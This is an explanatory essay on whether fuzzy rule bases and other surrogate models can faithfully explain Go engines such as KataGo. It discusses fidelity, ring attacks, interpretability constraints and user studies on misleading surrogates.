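In 2026, KataGo released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that they are significantly stronger and misread complicated fights less often, but it gives no results for rings. Transformers alone are unlikely to have solved the problem, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained lost most of its games to a ring attack. However, that network was much weaker than KataGo's, and the new ones may have trained more on rings. Finding out would require training a new attacker against them,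 because the old attackers had also stopped working against earlier repaired networks.

### What six numbers leave out

A ladder can affect the Tainan group's 2019 rules only by changing the six numbers they take from Darkforest. If Darkforest reads the ladder from D16 correctly, Black's win rate may be High without a white ladder breaker at Q4 and Medium with one. The rules' output could then change in the right direction. But the rule that fires when the breaker is present would describe the position only as one where Black's win rate is Medium, which is also true of many positions without a ladder.

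If Darkforest misses a ladder breaker, the fuzzy rules will miss it too. The top-move rate can't make up for this, because it describes the moves already played rather than the threat on the board.

The same applies to rings. A low win rate for Black might result from a doomed ring, a failed ladder or a small deficit in territory, and the rules can't distinguish between these causes. They therefore can't explain the engine's evaluation, even when their output is accurate.

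Fuzzy rules can be written in terms that people can check and test. For example, the rule "if a white stone is close to the ladder's path, starting the ladder is bad for Black" could use a fuzzy set for "close". A Go player could check the rule on the board, and a researcher could test it by moving the stone. Showing that the engine works this way would still require separate evidence, such as Du's experiment provides for part of Leela Zero's judgement.

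### A perfect copy repeats the engine's mistakes

Suppose KataGo outputs a win rate of 0.99 for itself in a position where it is about to lose a ring and the game. A surrogate with perfect fidelity also outputs 0.99. A second surrogate matches KataGo everywhere else but correctly outputs 0.01 here. If 1% of the test positions are of this kind, the second surrogate has an MSE of 0.01 × 0.98² = 0.0096 and the perfect copy has an MSE of 0, so the surrogate that is right more often gets the worse fidelity score.

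Zhou's distinction between the two goals of rule extraction implies that the second surrogate suits a learner and the copy suits someone who wants to understand KataGo. A description of KataGo that judges rings correctly omits one of the most important facts about the engine, which is that it can misjudge them. Readable rules based on liberties and eyes could easily have this fault, since they would treat a ring like any other group.

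The engine's mistakes are therefore useful for testing an explanation. Many different methods would agree that a player 50 points ahead is winning, but far fewer would rate a group as safe when it forms a ring and as doomed when changing one stone breaks the ring. A surrogate that reproduced both ratings without having seen ring positions would be much more likely to share something with the engine's method.

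The Tainan group tuned its 2019 rules to match ELF OpenGo's estimates, so a correct estimate would have counted as an error wherever the engine misread a ladder. The published data don't show how often this happened in the training games.

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) also uses engine output as "ground truth". It checks written explanations against KataGo's win rates at 2,000 simulations, using about 69,000 positions from games that experienced players had reviewed. This is reasonable for most positions in ordinary games. But KataGo has lost to ring attacks even with far more simulations, so an explanation that correctly warned that a ring would be captured could fail the check.

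For some local problems, the solvers in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* work out exactly whether a group lives or dies, so researchers can avoid relying on an engine's evaluation. Comparing both the engine and its surrogate with these solutions would show which of the surrogate's mistakes came from the engine and which came from the approximation.

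## Whether a fuzzy rule base explains the engine it imitates

Supporters of fuzzy rules as explanations point out that a Go teacher can read, check and correct them. Critics doubt that a teacher can still do so once an algorithm has tuned the rules, and some object to calling any surrogate an explanation.

An invented example helps to compare their arguments. Black and White each have a large group in the same corner. Neither group has an eye or a way out, so one of them will capture the other. Someone has fitted two rules to an engine's win rates in positions like this:

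- Few rule: if Black's group has few liberties, Black's win rate is 0.2.
- Many rule: if Black's group has many liberties, Black's win rate is 0.8.

A group with up to two liberties fully counts as having few, and one with six or more fully counts as having many. Between two and six, "few" falls in a straight line as "many" rises. As in a Takagi-Sugeno-Kang (TSK) fuzzy system, each rule's conclusion is a number instead of a fuzzy set. The output is the average of the two numbers, weighted by how far each rule holds: 0.20 for two liberties, 0.35 for three, 0.50 for four, 0.65 for five and 0.80 for six.

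### What a teacher can do with the rules

A Go teacher would quickly notice that these rules count Black's liberties alone, when in a race to capture they matter only in comparison with White's. The teacher can replace "many liberties" with "more liberties than White's group" and run the rules again. Finding and correcting the same fault in a neural network's weights would be far harder.

In *Explainable Fuzzy Systems* (2021), Alonso Moral, Castiello and colleagues develop this advantage into a method for designing fuzzy systems. In the preface, they call readable rules and fuzzy sets necessary but not sufficient for explanation, and they add a step that describes the system's reasoning in ordinary language. In *Fuzzy Rule-Based Explainer Systems for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Aghaeipoor, Sabokrou and Fernández apply fuzzy rules to neural networks because they think words are more intuitive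 than numerical thresholds. The Tainan group had a similar aim when it put win rates into words for learners.

Words that apply to a degree also suit an uncertain estimate. If one search gives a win rate of 0.59 and the next gives 0.61, a sharp boundary at 0.6 would change the verdict from Medium to High. With the Tainan group's untuned sets, the verdict only changes from fully Medium to 0.9 Medium and 0.1 High. But gradual change is wrong for some positions. A single liberty can decide a race to capture, while the two invented rules add only 0.15 to Black's win rate for each liberty.

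The teacher's correction makes the rules better advice about Go, but not necessarily a better description of the engine. *Explain the world* (Zhang, Wagner and Garibaldi) distinguishes rules that explain a system's behaviour from rules that also give insights into the real world. The second kind must capture causes.

### When several rules fire at once

With four liberties, both rules hold to degree 0.5 and the output is 0.5, which means an even game. Neither rule describes an even game. Giving the Few rule as the reason would suggest that Black is losing, and giving the Many rule would suggest that Black is winning.

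Each of the six inputs in the Tainan group's 2019 systems can belong to two neighbouring sets, so up to 2⁶ = 64 rules can fire for a single position, and these are harder to consider together than two. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2019) write in *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks* that fuzzy systems become less interpretable when each input activates too many rules. Mendel and Bonissone (2021) also discuss what such systems can explain in *Critical Thinking About Explainable AI (XAI) for Rule-Based Fuzzy Systems*.

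One response is to design the fuzzy sets so that usually only one rule fires. Many different positions then get the same output, as with the untuned rules for ELF OpenGo's win rate. Overlapping rules would give these positions different outputs, but no single rule would then explain each output.

Blending also allows tuning to produce rules that are wrong individually but right in combination. In a position with four liberties, conclusions of 0 and 1 give the same output as conclusions of 0.2 and 0.8. Wu and colleagues suggest an error measure that discourages this:

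E = Σₙ (eₙ − sₙ)² + λ Σₙ Σₖ wₙₖ (eₙ − yₖ)²

Here eₙ is the engine's win rate in position n, sₙ is the blended output, yₖ is the conclusion of rule k, and wₙₖ is that rule's share of the weight. The first sum measures the error of the blend, and the second the error of each rule on its own. If the engine's win rate is 0.5 with four liberties, conclusions of 0.2 and 0.8 give a blended error of 0, as do conclusions of 0 and 1. The second sum is 0.09 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second, so the more moderate pair scores better.

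The factor λ sets the balance between the two aims. A large λ would pull both conclusions towards 0.5 and make the output worse for two or six liberties. Wu and colleagues say that an earlier method based on the same idea needs too much memory for large data sets, and they call for a more efficient one.

### The same calculation as a network or a tree

Wu and colleagues also show that some fuzzy systems compute exactly the same function as other kinds of model. One is the radial basis function network, a neural network in which each unit responds according to how close the input is to the unit's centre. A TSK system matches such a network under these conditions:

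- There is one unit for each rule.
- Each rule's conclusion is a constant.
- The membership functions have the same form as the units' responses.
- The system multiplies the degrees of a rule's conditions, instead of taking the minimum.
- Both models combine their results in the same way, for example by a weighted average.

The invented rules meet these conditions for groups with two to six liberties. The degree of "few" depends only on the distance from two, and the degree of "many" only on the distance from six. The rules are therefore also a neural network with two units. If the boundary between "few" and "many" were sharp, at four liberties, instead of gradual, they would be a regression tree with a single split. A fuzzy regression tree, which can send a position down both branches to different degrees, is equivalent to a TSK system with constant conclusions.

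The two rules are readable because there are only two of them and a player can count liberties. Their if-then format adds little, since someone could also write a network with 10,000 units as 10,000 rules. These exact equivalences don't cover the Tainan group's Mamdani rules, which use minimums and a centre of gravity. But Wu and colleagues note that both types of fuzzy system are universal approximators, meaning that with enough rules they can match any continuous function as closely as desired. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the engine uses rules.

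### When "many" stops meaning many

Suppose that in all the training positions White's group has two liberties, the groups share none, and it is White's turn. Black then loses the capturing race with two liberties and wins it with three. If the engine's win rate for Black rises from 0.2 at two liberties to 0.8 at three, tuning can match both values exactly by making three liberties fully "many". A learner who reads the Many rule without seeing the tuned numbers might rely on three liberties against a group that has five.

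Hüllermeier (2017), a fuzzy-systems researcher, makes this criticism in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*. He writes that learning algorithms shape fuzzy sets mainly for good approximation rather than meaning, and that outliers can strongly influence the sets. In a section titled "The myth of interpretability", he concludes that fuzzy models learned from data are no more interpretable than other models, and often less so. He makes an exception for small models that experts write themselves, because their fuzzy sets are based on what the expert means by the words.

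Supporters agree that the words in fuzzy rules keep their meaning only if the system's design is constrained. The chapter *Interpretability Constraints and Criteria for Fuzzy Systems* in the book by Alonso Moral and colleagues states that fuzzy systems are "not interpretable per se" and reviews such constraints. A common one is the strong fuzzy partition, in which the membership degrees of all the sets for a variable add up to 1 at every value. According to *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), this guarantees many of the usual requirements, including that the sets are distinguishable and cover the whole scale.

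A strong partition would also constrain the algorithm that tuned the rules for ELF OpenGo's win rate. Neighbouring sets would have to share their sloping sides, which would cut the number of adjustable corner points from 44 to 22. The rules would be easier to read but probably less faithful to the engine.

But the constraint doesn't make a word keep its usual meaning. In the example, the memberships of "few" and "many" still add up to 1 after tuning has moved the boundary to between two and three liberties. The tuning algorithm would also need a limit on how far each set may move, preferably one chosen by Go players.

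Another approach keeps the tuned sets and changes the words that describe them. FURIA, an algorithm that learns fuzzy rules, gives each rule its own unnamed sets. *Factual and Counterfactual Explanation of Fuzzy Information Granules* describes a layer that adds words with the same meaning in every rule. With such a layer, the tuned Many rule might read "if Black's group has at least three liberties", which is clear enough for a teacher to see at once that the rule is too simple.

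### Too many rules to read

The two rules leave out White's liberties, the player to move, eyes and liberties the groups share. Adding these four inputs, with two sets for each, would raise the number of rules from 2 to 2⁵ = 32. Three sets for every input would raise it to 3⁵ = 243. The Tainan group's systems have 144 or 324 rules, too many to keep in mind at once.

Hüllermeier blames the flat structure of rule bases, in which each rule covers one small region of the inputs. A hierarchy of rule bases needs fewer rules. For example, one rule base could combine Black's simulation number, win rate and top-move rate into a score for Black, using 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 rules. A second could do the same for White with 12 more. If each score has three fuzzy sets, a third rule base needs nine rules to combine the scores, which makes 33 rules in total instead of 144.

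However, the two scores need meanings of their own, and "Black's prospects are medium" is harder to check than "Black's win rate is medium". Such a hierarchy also can't represent every relationship between the six inputs. Hüllermeier says that hierarchies are not widely used and warns that they could make fuzzy systems even less interpretable.

Choosing better inputs can also help. The teacher compares Black's liberties with White's, which turns two inputs into one. In simple capturing races, the difference in liberties and the player to move determine the winner.

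Recent experiments with users produced mixed results for rules. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two types of surrogate for small neural networks that classified wines or mushrooms by six attributes. One was a decision tree and the other a linear model, which multiplies each attribute by a weight. In the main study, 340 participants completed 27,600 trials with the tree, the weights or a mixture of the two. They had to predict the network's answer or change one attribute to change that answer.

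The weights helped more with wine, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped more with mushrooms, where they did not. When participants had to use the tree from memory, they found it harder and their predictions became significantly less accurate. This matters for Go because players have to rely on memory during a game. The trees used sharp thresholds, so the experiment doesn't show whether fuzzy words are easier to remember.

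People also disagree about whether rules explain anything. In a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 12 participants found rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand. But 12 also said the explanations were hard to understand because they gave no reasoning for the rules. The Many rule has the same weakness, because it links liberties to the win rate but leaves out the race. A 2024 survey cited in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) found that results from user studies are often inconsistent.

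### Different rules with the same output

Different rules can fit the engine equally well. In a second version of the example, "few" applies fully only to one liberty and falls to zero at seven, while "many" does the reverse. The conclusions are 0.05 and 0.95 instead of 0.2 and 0.8:

| Black's liberties | Original rules | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
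| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

If every group in the data has two to six liberties, the two versions have identical fidelity, even though they differ in what "few" means and how bad it is. Testing them on groups with one liberty, which the opponent can capture immediately, would show which version matches the engine better. But a rule base with dozens of adjustable numbers has many more versions that would fit about equally well, and a few extra tests would not eliminate them all.

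*Descriptive Stability of Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems* (Mencar and Castiello, 2021) measures how much learned rules change when the data change slightly. It compares rule bases from the rounds of a 10-fold cross-validation, in which any two training sets normally share eight ninths of their examples. The similarity score covers the variables, words, fuzzy sets and rules, and ranges from 0 for rule bases with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones.

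For one learning method, a fuzzy decision tree that classified beers, the average similarity between rule bases was 0.90. The least similar pair, at 0.74, had 29 and 24 rules, and 17 rules differed in their conditions. "High" bitterness peaked at 102 in one rule base and 146 in the other, so a bitterness of 102 was fully High in one and High to the degree 0.19 in the other.

Simplifying the fuzzy trees to make them more readable lowered their average similarity on all three data sets, from 0.90 to 0.85 for beer, from 0.83 to 0.68 for a second set and from 0.87 to 0.69 for a third. Mencar and Castiello suspect that each change affects similarity more in a smaller rule base. They don't report how accurate the rule bases were, so the experiment doesn't show that different rules predicted equally well.

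### High fidelity and misplaced trust

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether accurate surrogates can mislead the people who read them. They used data on about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States. First they asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

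Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite. It used race and gender but not jail terms or missed court dates. They fitted three sets of if-then rules to its predictions and measured fidelity on held-out data. Finally, they showed 41 of the students either the model itself or one of the three surrogates, and asked whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it:

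| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9% and 88% is very large. The students had also read a warning that the rules showed correlations, not causes. Of six others who could explore several explanations of the model interactively, only one trusted it. That group is too small to show that interaction solves the problem.

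The surrogates could avoid race and gender because other features contained much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can mislead in this way. In their proof, two inputs always have the same value. The model uses one and the surrogate uses the other, so their outputs never differ.

The same can happen with the Few and Many rules. Suppose the two groups have eight liberties between them in every position, and the engine uses only White's. Black's liberties then determine White's, so rules about Black's liberties could match the engine perfectly. A researcher could expose the difference by adding a liberty to Black's group without changing White's, which would raise the rules' output but not the engine's. The Tainan group's brain-wave rules are a more extreme case, because the engine never receives the player's brain waves.

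Researchers can look inside some models and check which inputs matter. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of simplifying random forests, which combine many decision trees. Using 11 simulated settings and 67 real data sets, they measured how well each method matched the forest's predictions and whether it used the same variables. No method was best at everything. In the simulated classification tasks, picking the forest's most typical tree gave the closest match in variables, but a different method had the best overall results on the real data sets. They conclude that matching predictions is not enough to explain a forest. For a Go network, checking more than the predictions takes experiments like Du's on ladders.

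### Rules from the start

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects using surrogates to explain black-box models when the decisions are important. A surrogate that perfectly reproduced what the model computes would be the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler surrogate must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user may not know which.

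This last problem is smaller in Go. A teacher who has the engine can compare its win rate with the rules' output and ignore the rules when the two differ. But agreement doesn't show that the rules reach their output for the same reasons as the engine. Rudin gives an example in which a surrogate refers to race although the original model uses only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment showed the reverse, with surrogates that left out race although the original model used it.

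Rudin recommends building models that are understandable from the start. One of her examples is a model with three rules based on age and past crimes. It predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin argues that simple models often do as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features.

The stones on a Go board are not features of that kind. Even the best rules that Press and Golubev found often failed to distinguish good positions from near misses. Readable rules are therefore far from replacing an engine, though they can replace it in small parts of the game. In a race between two groups without eyes or shared liberties, the player to move wins if their group has at least as many liberties as the opponent's. This rule is exact for simple races and doesn't have to be fitted to an engine.

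Rudin proposes calling surrogates of complex models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than "explanations". The Few and Many rules would then summarise how the engine's win rate for Black rises with Black's liberties in the positions tested. That summary would be correct even if the engine computed the win rate from White's liberties alone.
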